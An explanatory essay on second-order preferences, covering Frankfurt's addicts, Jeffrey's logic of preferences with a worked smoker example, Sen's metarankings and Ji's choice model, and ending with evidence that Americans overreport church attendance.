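# Second-order preferences and the wish to be a better person than one is

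## What does it mean to want to want something?

A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Most preferences concern things or actions, such as tea over coffee or staying in over going out, and philosophers call these first-order preferences. But people also often wish their own tastes and urges were different. A believer prays every evening out of duty, finds it tedious, and wishes it were as appealing as a good novel. A faithful husband feels drawn to a colleague and wishes he did not. Both hope to change what they want more than what they do, since the believer already prays and the husband already goes home to his wife.

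In a passage from *Letters to Malcolm* (reprinted by the C.S. Lewis Institute, 2020), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis admitted that he found prayer irksome. He welcomed excuses to skip it, felt relieved when it was over, and let himself be distracted by trifles that would never have pulled him away from a crossword. Skimping on prayer bothered him less than the fact that it was a duty. He reasoned that if God created people to enjoy him, something is wrong with a person who does not. He compared such a person to a rose-tree that dislikes producing roses: "Surely it ought to want to?" He kept praying and hoped that duty would one day turn into delight.

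Jimmy Carter gave an example from marriage in a *Playboy* interview while running for US president in 1976, which The American Presidency Project keeps online. He said he had loved no woman but his wife, but had looked at many women with lust and so "committed adultery in my heart many times". He was applying a standard he took from Christ, which covers wanting as well as acting. He counted the lust as a sin and said he tried not to sin deliberately, so it is fair to infer that he wished the attraction gone, though he did not say so outright.

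People also have such preferences about one another. The economics paper *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) opens with a wife upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't tell him to do them, and she replies that he should want to. If he washed them because she asked, she would get clean dishes but only part of what she wanted.

### Frankfurt's definitions

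The usual vocabulary comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it. Frankfurt uses "desire" broadly, so a person can want something without feeling anything in particular, without knowing it, and while wanting something else much more. He therefore uses a separate term, the person's will, for the desire that actually gets the person to act. In the language of preferences, the will corresponds to the effective preference, the one that determines what the person does. A will in this sense differs from an intention. Someone may firmly intend to stay at their desk but go out anyway because the desire to go out was stronger. Their will was then the desire to go out.

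A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, some first-order desire. Frankfurt gives the example of a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to want the drug himself, because he thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants a real inclination to take the drug, not just an imitation of the sensations. But he does not want to take it, and he may prudently put it out of his reach before the craving arrives. Giving him a dose now might satisfy none of his desires. So a person can want to want something without wanting it at all.

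A man might instead want the desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. He wants it to be strong enough that he sits down and works, and he isn't curious about what it feels like. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Unlike in the physician's case, we can infer that this man already wants to work, because nobody can coherently want their desire to work to move them if they have no such desire. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows for a possible exception, in which someone admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves them, without knowing what that is.

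Carter's case shows why the distinction is useful. His desire to be loyal was effective, and presumably he wanted it to be, so his second-order volition was satisfied. But he also had a second-order desire to be without the competing attraction, and that desire was not satisfied. Lewis's case is harder to classify. He did pray, so some desire to pray was already effective, but he prayed out of duty and wanted to pray out of delight. On Frankfurt's logic, if he wanted delight to move him, he must already have had at least a little of it. Lewis does mention days when his prayers were full of comfort, followed by days when they were a burden again.

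Frankfurt writes about desires, which can have a single object, while decision theorists write about preferences, which compare at least two. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey restated second-order desires as preferences in 1974, when he asked how a formal theory could represent someone who smokes but would prefer to prefer not smoking.

### Three addicts and a question about free will

Frankfurt's best-known characters are three drug addicts with the same physiological condition, who all take the drug whenever the craving comes.

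The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and fails every time. He has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. He also has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should be his will. Through this volition, as Frankfurt puts it, he identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire for the drug. He can therefore meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his.

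The wanton addict has the same craving and may have the same aversion to it. He may also be clever about getting his next dose, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for any agent without second-order volitions, including animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton with conflicting desires will be a little dissatisfied whatever he does, but he has no stake in which desire is stronger, so he cannot lose the struggle as the unwilling addict does. Frankfurt denies that wantons are persons, however well they reason, though he admits that this usage is somewhat arbitrary for a creature that has second-order desires but no second-order volitions.

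The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that the addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he approved of wanting it. Yet he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so, since his desire leads him to act both because he is addicted and because he wants it to. On this account, freedom of the will is being free to have the will one wants, just as freedom of action is being free to do what one wants.

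Frankfurt notes that people may form their second-order volitions capriciously and with no moral basis, and his definitions allow for a person who wishes to be more ruthless. The wish to be a better person is the special case in which someone wants certain desires because they think those desires are better. This wish need not involve a struggle. Some people are kind when they want to be kind without giving it any thought, and others are just as thoughtlessly nasty when they meant to be kind. Philosophers have disputed Frankfurt's account of identification most. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is only one more competing desire, and is no more the person's own than the others.

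### Wanting a desire as a means

The physician wants a craving because it would be useful to him, and many everyday second-order desires are like this. Suppose someone is sleepy and needs to be alert, but the only caffeine in the house is in a soft drink they can't stand. They don't want to drink it, but they want to want it, because then they would drink it and wake up. This second-order desire comes entirely from their first-order desire to be awake, and it would disappear if they had a coffee they liked.

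That sort of substitution would not satisfy Lewis. If he could pray as often and as attentively as he thought right but still felt reluctant, he would still be troubled, because the reluctance itself was what troubled him. A harmless version of the drug would satisfy an addict who hates his craving only because he is losing his health and his job to the drug, but not one who hates being someone whose cravings run his life. The difference matters when listing what a person ultimately cares about. The sleepy person's wish adds nothing to a list that already includes being awake, whereas Lewis's wish needs its own entry.

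### Reflex and reflection

Frankfurt says little about what in the mind produces the two orders. The psychologist Xingyu (Shirley) Liu proposes an answer in a paper with McKenzie, Winkielman and McCullough, which Liu's *CV* (2025) lists as in preparation. On this view, first-order preferences are reflexive, meaning that a person tends to act on them without deliberating. Second-order preferences are reflective and informed by the person's values and beliefs. Someone may be drawn to an affair by reflex, then think of their partner's faithfulness and wish they preferred to be faithful too. Reflexive preferences can include habits as well as bodily urges. A workaholic's preference for working all the time, for example, probably began as a considered belief in hard work and became a habit. Liu and colleagues connect the two orders with dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast,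 intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking.

They suppose that people get some utility from satisfying their reflexes and some from living up to their reflections, and they recommend acting on whichever preference yields more, which is not always the reflective one. Self-control then means acting on the second-order preference despite a conflicting first-order one, and a person lacks it when they follow the reflex although following the reflection would have left them better off. The recommendation needs a common scale for the pleasure of a lapse and the satisfaction of being faithful, and it is far from obvious that people have one.

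This is a plausible account of where many of these conflicts come from, but as a definition it would not match Frankfurt's, because the two distinctions cut across each other. His wanton can deliberate at length about how to get what he wants without having any second-order volition. His spontaneously kind person satisfies a second-order volition without reflecting at the time. An example from health psychology shows how easily the two distinctions can be confused. *A meta-theoretical framework for organizing and integrating theory and research on motivation* contrasts an automatic desire for a freshly baked cookie with a reflective desire to avoid eating it. Both are first-order desires, since both are about the cookie. The person has a second-order desire only if they would rather not want the cookie at all.

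### Weakness of will, changes of mind and belief in belief

An unsatisfied second-order preference is different from akrasia, or weakness of will, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes akrasia as free, intentional action against one's judgement of what is best overall. That judgement is about actions, and a person can make it without any opinion about their desires. Mele, in *Akrasia, self-control, and second-order desires* (1992), argues that an action can be akratic whether or not the agent has a relevant higher-order desire at the time. J. L. Austin's example, which the Encyclopedia quotes, is a diner who calmly helps himself to two segments of an ice-cream dessert that has only one for each guest. He may think he ought to leave the second segment but have no view on whether he should like ice cream. Lewis, by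 contrast, is not akratic in saying his prayers, because he thinks he should say them, but his wish about his desires is still unmet. Even the unwilling addict is a doubtful case of akrasia, because akratic action has to be free and Frankfurt stipulates that the craving is irresistible.

Akrasia also requires the person to judge, at the moment of acting, that they should act otherwise. Someone who vows in January to read the Bible every day, and by March sincerely thinks the vow was a mistake, has changed their mind. The philosopher Richard Holton would still call some of these cases weakness of will, if the person drops the resolution because of the reluctance it was meant to withstand. But a broken resolution is a mismatch between an earlier intention and a later act, while a conflict between first- and second-order preferences can exist entirely in the present. For example, a person can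 prefer to stay in bed and at the same time wish they preferred to get up for church.

A third confusion is common in religion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Belief* discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people who struggle to believe something often find it much easier to think that they ought to believe it. A child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus may still feel that one is supposed to believe in him, and push the doubts away. The child has a view about a belief, and can have it without wanting any of their desires to change. A commenter raised a similar problem on *Stanovich on CEV*, a web post that reproduces several pages by the psychologist Keith Stanovich. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is an idea about what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) The commenter asked how to tell a smoker who would prefer to prefer not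 to smoke from one who merely believes it is good to think smoking is bad. Both may well say the same words, and so may someone who is only paying lip service and means by "I ought to quit" that most people would say so.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

People use the word "consistent" for three different conditions, and much of the argument about second-order preferences depends on which one they mean.

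Internal coherence concerns preferences of a single order. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* gives the example of Yolanda, who prefers blueberries to strawberries. Nobody can fault her for that, but if she also prefers cherries to blueberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. If she prefers strawberries to cherries, her preferences run in a circle. Agreement between orders means that a person's effective preferences are the ones they prefer to have. Stanovich, in *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in calling this rational integration. Agreement between professed ideals and conduct means that people act like the kind of person they say they want to be.

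A person can have any one of these without the others. Suppose Ruth has a free half-hour every evening, and she prefers reading a novel to doing a crossword, a crossword to a walk, and a walk to prayer. She reads every evening but wishes she preferred to pray, and she tells her friends at church that she wants to be someone who puts prayer first. Her preferences are coherent, but they are not the ones she wants, and she does not live as she says she wants to.

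A fickle woman might prefer a novel to a crossword, a crossword to a walk, a walk to a novel, and all three to prayer. She enjoys being like this and would not change it, though she tells her friends otherwise for show. Her first-order and second-order preferences agree, even though her first-order preferences are circular and she never does what she professes.

Or suppose she does pray every evening, because she couldn't bear for her friends to find out she hadn't. Privately, she would much rather be a person who preferred the novel and didn't care what they thought. When prayer isn't an option, her preferences among amusements are still circular. Her conduct matches the ideal she professes, but her preferences are not coherent, and her first-order and second-order preferences don't agree.

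Trying to bring first-order preferences into line with second-order ones may even make a person less coherent. In the pages that *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces, Stanovich gives this as one reason humans are often less rational than bees, if being rational means obeying the axioms of utility theory, the formal conditions that rule out circles like Ruth's. Stanovich counts animals among Frankfurt's wantons, so a bee has no second-order preferences. A smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke has one, and trying to satisfy it can make the smoker's first-order preferences shift with the context of the choice. The argument applies to people still making that effort, and gives no reason to expect the same instability in someone who has already succeeded, or in the willing addict, whose preferences agreed from the start.

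## Can decision theory represent a preference about preferences?

Decision theorists describe an agent by a ranking of options, and many economists infer that ranking from what the agent chooses. Ruth, for example, reads a novel every evening but wishes she preferred to pray. On this approach she is someone who prefers novels, and her wish goes unrecorded because her choices don't reveal it.

The problem is how preference is defined. According to the theory of revealed preference, as Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) describe it in *Preference Change*, a person strictly prefers one thing to another if and only if they never choose the other when both are available. Nobody can then act against a preference, because the act would show that they never had it. Giving Ruth a preference for praying alongside her preference for reading doesn't help either. Strohmaier and Messerli hold that strict preference,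 by its meaning, rules out preferring both A to B and B to A. They allow that this rule is less plausible for preferences that count for something but can be outweighed. However, a preference that settles what Ruth would rather do, all things considered, can favor only one of the two.

Most philosophers and decision theorists reject the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the majority view is that a preference is a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices and is distinct from them. Strohmaier and Messerli likewise treat preferences as mental states that cause people to choose as they do. If preferences are mental states, a person can have attitudes towards them, and we can ask whether someone should always act on them. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses Andreou's view that people with disorderly preferences may sometimes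 have to choose against them to avoid defeating their own ends. A strict believer in revealed preference could not state that view. To represent Ruth's wish, a formal theory also needs a way to rank preferences as it ranks novels and prayers.

### Jeffrey's proposal

Whether an agent can rank her own preferences depends on what kinds of things she can rank. In Leonard Savage's 1954 system, an agent ranks acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each possible state of nature. The agent herself stands outside nature, and Richard Jeffrey objected to this separation. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), he argued that the human agent is part of nature and that people rank propositions, which are roughly sets of possible states of nature. "It rains tomorrow" and "I smoke tonight" are both propositions.

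"I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition. Like a proposition about rain, it is true or false, and a person can be glad or sorry that it is true. Jeffrey used this in *Preference Among Preferences* (1974) to build a logic in which preferences can themselves be objects of preference. Moutafakis (1987) explains in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences* that Jeffrey introduced a connective, "Pref", that joins two sentences into a new one, much as "implies" does. Because the result is a sentence, it can go on either side of another "Pref".

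Let S stand for "he smokes" and A for "he abstains". Jeffrey's example is a heavy smoker of whom two things are true:

S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

The upper line means that he prefers smoking to abstaining. The lower line means that he would rather be someone who prefers abstaining than someone who prefers smoking. The two lines are compatible because the first compares acts and the second compares preferences. He would contradict himself only if he also preferred abstaining to smoking ("A Pref S"), which he wishes he did but doesn't.

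The nesting can continue, though Stanovich thinks three levels above the first is a realistic limit for most people. In the pages that *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces, he imagines a smoker called John who asks himself how he feels about his wish to lose the taste for smoking. If John endorses the wish, Stanovich expects him to feel more pressure to act on it, for example by joining a programme for quitting or avoiding smoky bars. If John instead finds that he cares more about smoking than about having the wish, Stanovich suspects that the wish would wear away, which would also bring his preferences into agreement. Jeffrey's approach allows John to compare smoking with a wish about smoking, even though they are of different orders, because it puts all propositions in one ranking.

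### The smoker in numbers

Jeffrey also had a rule for how desirable a proposition is. A proposition can usually come true in several ways, some better than others. Its desirability is the average value of those ways, each weighted by how probable it is if the proposition is true:

V(X) = sum of P(w given X) × V(w), over every way w in which X could be true.

Suppose a smoker considers four situations he might be in, with the invented values below. Abstaining contentedly is by far the best, and abstaining with a craving is the worst. The two columns of probabilities describe the same man, but in one he thinks it 5 per cent likely that he already prefers abstaining, and in the other 10 per cent.

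| Situation | Value | Probability (5 per cent version) | Probability (10 per cent version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes and prefers smoking | 2 | 0.855 | 0.81 |
| Abstains but prefers smoking | 0 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| Smokes but prefers abstaining | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Abstains and prefers abstaining | 5 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

In the 5 per cent version, the values of the two acts are:

- Smoking: (0.855 × 2 + 0.005 × 1) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.99
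- Abstaining: (0.095 × 0 + 0.045 × 5) ÷ 0.14 ≈ 1.61

The same rule gives the values of the two preferences:

- Preferring smoking: (0.855 × 2 + 0.095 × 0) ÷ 0.95 = 1.8
- Preferring abstaining: (0.005 × 1 + 0.045 × 5) ÷ 0.05 = 4.6

So he prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would much rather prefer abstaining. Both preferences follow from the same values and probabilities. His preferences aren't circular, so nobody could use him as a money pump by selling him a series of trades that leaves him worse off.

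The two results differ because, if he abstains, there is a 68 per cent chance (0.095 out of 0.14) that he wants to smoke, and that combination is worth nothing to him. If he prefers abstaining, there is a 90 per cent chance that he also abstains, and that combination is worth 5.

In the 10 per cent version he still follows whichever preference he has nine times out of ten, and the two preferences are still worth 1.8 and 4.6. But now abstaining comes out ahead:

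- Smoking: (0.81 × 2 + 0.01 × 1) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.99
- Abstaining: (0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5) ÷ 0.18 = 2.5

He switches to abstaining when he thinks it about 7 per cent likely that he prefers it, even though abstaining has not become any more pleasant. He switches because abstaining is now better evidence that he is the sort of man he would like to be, since he prefers to abstain in half the situations in which he does.

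This is where a causal decision theorist would object. On the causal view, an agent should ask what an act would bring about and ignore what it would merely indicate. If leaving the cigarettes alone tonight won't change what he prefers, he should hold the chance of each preference fixed at 90 and 10 per cent, whatever he does:

- Smoking: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9
- Abstaining: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

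He should therefore smoke. Abstaining for the sake of the evidence would be like avoiding the doctor in order to be healthy, because healthy people seldom go. By the causal calculation, he should abstain only if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he already prefers abstaining. The answer could change if he were deciding about a whole year, since a year without cigarettes might well change his tastes, and a causal theorist would count that effect.

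The objection does not apply to the second-order preference, because what a man prefers affects what he does. A causal theorist can therefore also value preferring abstaining at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, against 1.8 for preferring smoking. The first-order and second-order preferences can conflict on either theory, and they do so more often on the causal theory, since under that theory the man in the 10 per cent version also smokes.

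The 10 per cent version is also odd because the man is badly wrong about his own preference. He thinks it 90 per cent likely that he prefers smoking, but by Jeffrey's calculation he prefers abstaining. If he did the sums and became certain of this, abstaining would be worth 5 to him and smoking 1, so the preference would hold. In the 5 per cent version, the man does prefer smoking, and if he became certain of it, smoking would be worth 2 and abstaining 0. But he could then no longer use Jeffrey's rule to work out what a preference for abstaining would be worth, because the rule would require him to divide by the probability that he has it, which would be zero. To keep a second-order preference of this kind, he needs either a little doubt about what he prefers or some other way to evaluate a preference he is sure he lacks. The obvious candidate is to imagine what would happen if he had it.

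### Must a rational agent approve of her own preferences?

Jeffrey's proposal seems made for people like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whom it would model as having preferences she prefers not to have. But the philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued in 2018 that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If so, the model could not represent a rational addict who wishes she preferred something else.

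A simple argument for this conclusion needs three assumptions. One is that a person who prefers smoking is more likely to smoke than a person who prefers abstaining. Another is that she judges possible preferences by the values she has now. The last is that an act is worth the same to her whichever preference it comes from. Let p be the chance that she smokes if she prefers smoking, and q the smaller chance that she smokes if she prefers abstaining. Then preferring smoking is better than preferring abstaining by

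(p − q) × (value of smoking − value of abstaining).

If she prefers smoking, both brackets are positive, so she must prefer to prefer it. Suppose that smoking is worth 2 and abstaining 0, whatever she prefers, and that she follows her preference nine times out of ten. Preferring smoking is then worth 1.8 and preferring abstaining only 0.2, because a preference for abstaining would usually keep her from smoking, the option she values more.

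The conclusion doesn't apply to the smoker in the table because he violates the last assumption. Abstaining is worth 0 to him when he would rather smoke and 5 when he would rather not. He satisfies the other two assumptions, since he usually acts on whatever preference he has and applies the same four values throughout.

The assumption he breaks is reasonable for many choices. Someone choosing between two roads to work usually cares about arriving, and wouldn't much care about having a different taste in roads. The assumption is much less reasonable for prayer or marriage. Lewis cared whether he prayed gladly or reluctantly, and it would be strange to tell him that a prayer must be worth the same either way. Even the smoker has an ordinary reason to care about what he wants, since going without something hurts more when one wants it. An argument that requires people not to care about their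 desires in this way excludes most of the cases that make second-order preferences interesting.

A critic can also object that if the smoker cares about his preferences in the same way as he cares about his lungs, he simply has one ordinary ranking of four complete situations, with values of 5, 2, 1 and 0. Ji (2025) reports in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* that Bruckner wants to fold second-order preferences into the analysis of first-order ones. Jeffrey can accept this, because he wanted to put preferences and acts into the same ranking. But imagine two smokers who give the same values to the four situations. One is ashamed of being ruled by a craving and regards it as foreign to him, while the other has merely noticed that people who don't like cigarettes have an easier time. Jeffrey's numbers are the same for both, so they can represent the wish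 to prefer abstaining but not whether a person disowns the craving. Pérez Carballo's doubt about the model seems right on that point, even if one rejects the assumption about the value of acts.

Anyone persuaded by the argument needs another description of the unwilling addict. Perhaps she prefers, all things considered, not to take the drug, but takes it anyway because of the craving. Her conflict would then be between her preference and her behaviour, and we could no longer infer what she prefers from what she does, at least in her case. Jeffrey himself held only that choice ought to reveal preference, in the sense that an agent ought to choose one of the options she ranks highest, and an addict may fail to do so. Or perhaps she prefers the drug but judges this preference to be a mistake, as people can judge a fear of spiders to be groundless and still feel it. Such a judgement is a belief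 about what is worth wanting. It need not appear in her ranking, so no calculation about which preference would serve her better can refute it.

### Sen's rankings of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen thought that describing a person takes more than one preference ranking. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complained that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions might choose with perfect consistency but "must be a bit of a fool".

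Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) contrasts two ways people depart from self-interest. In sympathy, another person's good or bad fortune affects one's own welfare. In commitment, one acts on a principle whether or not one's own welfare gains by it. A woman who stops to help a stranded driver because the sight distresses her is acting from sympathy, and an economist can count her relief as part of her welfare. If she would have happily driven on but stops because she thinks she should, she is acting from commitment, and her choice no longer shows what is best for her. Sen concluded that economists need a richer structure than a single preference ranking, one that includes "metarankings", or rankings of rankings.

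Ruth can order three evening pastimes, such as a novel, a crossword and prayer, in six ways if there are no ties. The order she acts on is novel, crossword, prayer. A metaranking ranks the six orders themselves, and she might put prayer, novel, crossword at the top. She can also rank novel, prayer, crossword above her current order, even though she would still read most nights. This helps describe self-improvement, which is often gradual. She need not have a view about every pair of orders. She may not care whether the crossword comes above or below the novel, so long as prayer comes above both.

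Sen had already used rankings of this kind in 1974 to think about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people must each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while someone who betrays a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. A selfish player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 2 each when they could have had 3. Sen suggested that morality could rank the preferences a player might have, with wanting to cooperate whatever the other does at the top, wanting to cooperate as long as the other does in the middle, and selfishness at the bottom. If two selfish people acted as though they had the top-ranked preference, they would get 3 each, which is better even by their selfish standards.

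The arrangement works only if both of them act as though they were unselfish. If only one does, she gets 1, so a selfish person has no selfish reason to move up a moral ranking of preferences alone. Moreover, a person can rank preferences by how moral they are without wanting to have the most moral ones. Someone may agree that unconditional generosity is the most moral disposition and have no wish to acquire it. To represent the wish to be a better person, the metaranking has to reflect what the person wants as well as what they think morality favours.

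Ji criticises Sen on other grounds, saying that Sen technically offered a first-order preference over numbers, with higher numbers standing for more moral outcomes. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Sen's idea of a metaranking, which ranks whole orderings.

### Preferring to act as if one had a preference

Sen's selfish players gain by acting as if they had preferences they lack. Ji builds a theory on such behaviour. For Ji, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one held it. In his theory, Bob chooses from a menu of options and Amy judges what his choices reveal about him. They may be two people or one person in two roles.

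The definition is narrower than Frankfurt's. The wife upset about the undone dishes may mind that her husband deliberately chose not to wash them. Or she may mind that he dislikes washing dishes, and would still mind if he did them willingly. Ji's theory covers his choice but sets aside his dislike, so it cannot describe Lewis's complaint. Lewis already behaved as if he preferred praying to skipping it. Jeffrey's table can represent that complaint because it distinguishes abstaining with a craving from abstaining gladly.

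Ji started from a 1980 thought experiment by the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén, in which brain surgery will take away a patient's ability to tell some things apart. She can keep her preference for water over petrol or for orange juice over grape juice, but not both. She will obviously keep the first, because more depends on it. Halldén inferred that a preference is worth as much as the difference in value between the two things it compares. But his patient ranks only preferences she already has and thinks correct. To describe someone who wants a preference they lack, Ji gives Amy her own ideal ranking, which Bob need not share.

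The value of choosing an option x from a menu A is then

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v measures how good an option is by the ideal ranking, and r(A) is the reference option, the one on the same menu that Amy compares the choice with. Ji derives the formula from axioms about Amy's preferences between choices. The central axiom is that, for any two menus, she values some choice from one exactly as much as some choice from the other. The idea behind it is that people judge a choice by its alternatives. A poor woman who gives $100 to charity may deserve more praise than a rich woman who gives the same, and the rich woman would have to give far more to deserve as much. When a menu has only one item, we learn nothing from the choice, and its value is zero.

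Suppose a man who drinks too much gives coffee an ideal value of 3 and beer 1. If his reference is the best option on the menu, choosing coffee is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and choosing beer is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so he can feel guilt but never pride. Ji calls this attitude pure paternalism. If his reference is the worst option, coffee is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and beer is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so he can feel pride but never guilt. Ji calls this pure libertarianism.

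Most people are somewhere in between, and Ji's most distinctive result concerns them. Suppose a man must divide some money with a stranger. He expects to be selfish but would like to be fair. The fair split has an ideal value of 3 and the selfish split 1. He compares his choice with the selfish one he expects to make, so choosing the fair split is worth 3 − 1 = 2, and he is proud of it. Then someone adds a third split that gives both of them more than either of the others, with an ideal value of 4. Anybody would take it, so he now compares his choice with the third split, and taking it is worth 4 − 4 = 0. He gets a better outcome but loses the chance to show that he is fair. If the extra money is small enough, he would be happier without the offer.

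The formula also explains why choice data looked so unpromising. As long as the menu stays the same, v(r(A)) is constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which option ranks highest. Ji concludes that a second-order preference is then indistinguishable in behaviour from a first-order one. Jeffrey's smoker only ever chooses between smoking and abstaining, so his choices could never reveal his second-order preference, which can show up only when the menu changes.

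A preference about preferences may show up, unexpectedly, as a wish to lose the better option. Ji extends the formula to people who also care about outcomes by adding the ordinary value of the option chosen. Suppose smoking gives a man 3 in enjoyment and abstaining 0, while his ideal ranking gives smoking 0 and abstaining 2. With both available, smoking has the higher total, 3 against 2, so he smokes. If he also measures himself against the ideal, he subtracts 2 for guilt, which leaves 1. If he could only abstain, he would get 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. If he could only smoke, he would get the full 3, because nobody can feel guilty about a choice they didn't have. He would therefore prefer not to have the option of abstaining. People do behave like this, for example when they cross the road to avoid someone collecting for charity. But an addict who locks the drug away wants to remove the option of using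 it, and on these numbers this man would never want to remove the option of smoking.

Ji's most direct proposal for observing preferences about preferences is to study how people choose one another. A player who cares only about money sees how each candidate behaved in an earlier game with other people, then picks one to divide a sum between the two of them. By ranking the candidates, the player ranks their preferences. Ji says people do something similar in dating, hiring and elections. The player's choice does reveal a preference about preferences, but one of the same kind as the sleepy person's wish to like a soft drink. The player wants a generous divider only for the sake of the money, and would accept a mean one who was certain to pay more.

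## How far do people fall short of the religious commitment they want?

People can fall short of the religious commitment they want in at least three ways. They may want to practise more than they do, such as by going to church every Sunday. They may want to believe in God but find that they don't. Or they may believe and practise but still want to care about God more than they do, as Lewis did when he found prayer irksome. Researchers have measured only the first gap with any precision, because they can count how many people attend church but can't observe how many are glad to be there.

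Two famous Christian passages show how different such conflicts can be. In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls praying as a young man, "Grant me chastity and continence, but not yet." He was afraid that God would immediately cure him of a lust he would rather satisfy than lose. In Frankfurt's terms, he had a second-order desire to be chaste but no second-order volition, since he did not yet want that desire to govern what he did. In chapter 7 of his letter to the Romans, Paul describes someone who delights in God's law but breaks it anyway: "the evil which I would not, that I do." Paul adds that it is no longer he who does it but the sin living in him. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would say much the same of his craving. Both Augustine and the man in Paul's letter might have told a pollster that they wished they were better, though only the second would have welcomed an instant cure.

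### Claimed and counted attendance

For decades, about 40 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they had been to church or synagogue in the past week. Hadaway and Marler (1998), in *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, describe testing that figure with the sociologist Mark Chaves in a study published in 1993. They compared polls with attendance counts from Protestant churches in one Ohio county and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses. About 20 per cent of Protestants and 28 per cent of Catholics were in church, compared with 40 and 50 per cent in the polls. Chaves and Cavendish (1994), in *More Evidence on U.S. Catholic Church Attendance*, extended the Catholic count to 48 dioceses and got 26.7 per cent. Hadaway and Marler also went back to the Ohio county and counted heads at 38 masses. They found 24 per cent of Catholics at mass in an average week, while 51 per cent of those polled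 said they had gone.

Part of the difference came from how pollsters asked. Smith (1996), in *A Review of Church Attendance Measures*, found that headcounts came to between 52 and 59 per cent of the attendance reported in ordinary surveys, while more careful surveys came to about 75 per cent of it. In one of the careful surveys, interviewers rang people on Mondays and asked them to go through everything they had done the day before, without mentioning church. About 27 per cent reported attending a service, or nearly 30 per cent after an allowance for other days, against 37 to 43 per cent in ordinary surveys. Some people count Bible study, choir practice or, in the case of one man in Ohio, mowing the church lawn as attending. Headcounts, for their part, can be too low because they miss weekday services. In the 1990s, then, reported attendance was probably between 1.3 and 1.9 times actual attendance.

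A headcount can't show whether the same people come every week. In *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, the economist Devin Pope (2024) avoided this problem by tracking 2.1 million mobile phones from April 2019 to February 2020. He counted a visit to a place of worship if it fell on that religion's main day of worship, and compared the results with a Pew Research Center survey.

| Attends | Survey | Phones |
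|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |
| At least monthly | 30% | 21% |
| Weekly | 22% | 5% |

The phone data show more yearly attenders than the survey partly because they include visits for weddings and funerals, which the survey question excluded. Pope used a lenient threshold for weekly attendance, requiring visits in only 36 of 47 weeks.

The 5 per cent figure is still uncertain. Lyman Stone objected that people leave their phones at home or lose signal inside churches. Pope answered in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024) that 87 per cent of regular worshippers in his own survey said they always or almost always took their phones. But even small gaps in the phone data can greatly change the weekly figure, because it depends on a cut-off. Someone who attended 42 weeks, and whose phone missed one visit in five, would be recorded about 34 times and would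 not count as weekly. Pope also had to adjust for a location database that listed about 228,000 of an estimated 380,000 places of worship. When he counted visits on any day of the week, the weekly figure rose to 9 per cent, which he thinks is too high because it includes parents dropping children at church preschools.

His estimate that about 14 per cent of Americans attend in a typical week is a better figure for this purpose, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. If 22 per cent really went weekly, attendance in a typical week would be about 22 per cent, plus anyone less regular. A government survey in which people account for the whole previous day puts attendance on a typical Sunday in 2019 at 19 per cent. The shortfall is real but much smaller than the gap between 22 and 5 per cent suggests.

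People's claims about attendance can also hide a decline. According to Hadaway and Marler, Mass attendance in the Archdiocese of San Francisco fell from 205,000 in 1961 to 107,000 in 1996, while the share of Catholics claiming to attend was about the same in surveys from 1972 and 1996. This is a reason for caution about *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026), which relies on Pew's surveys.

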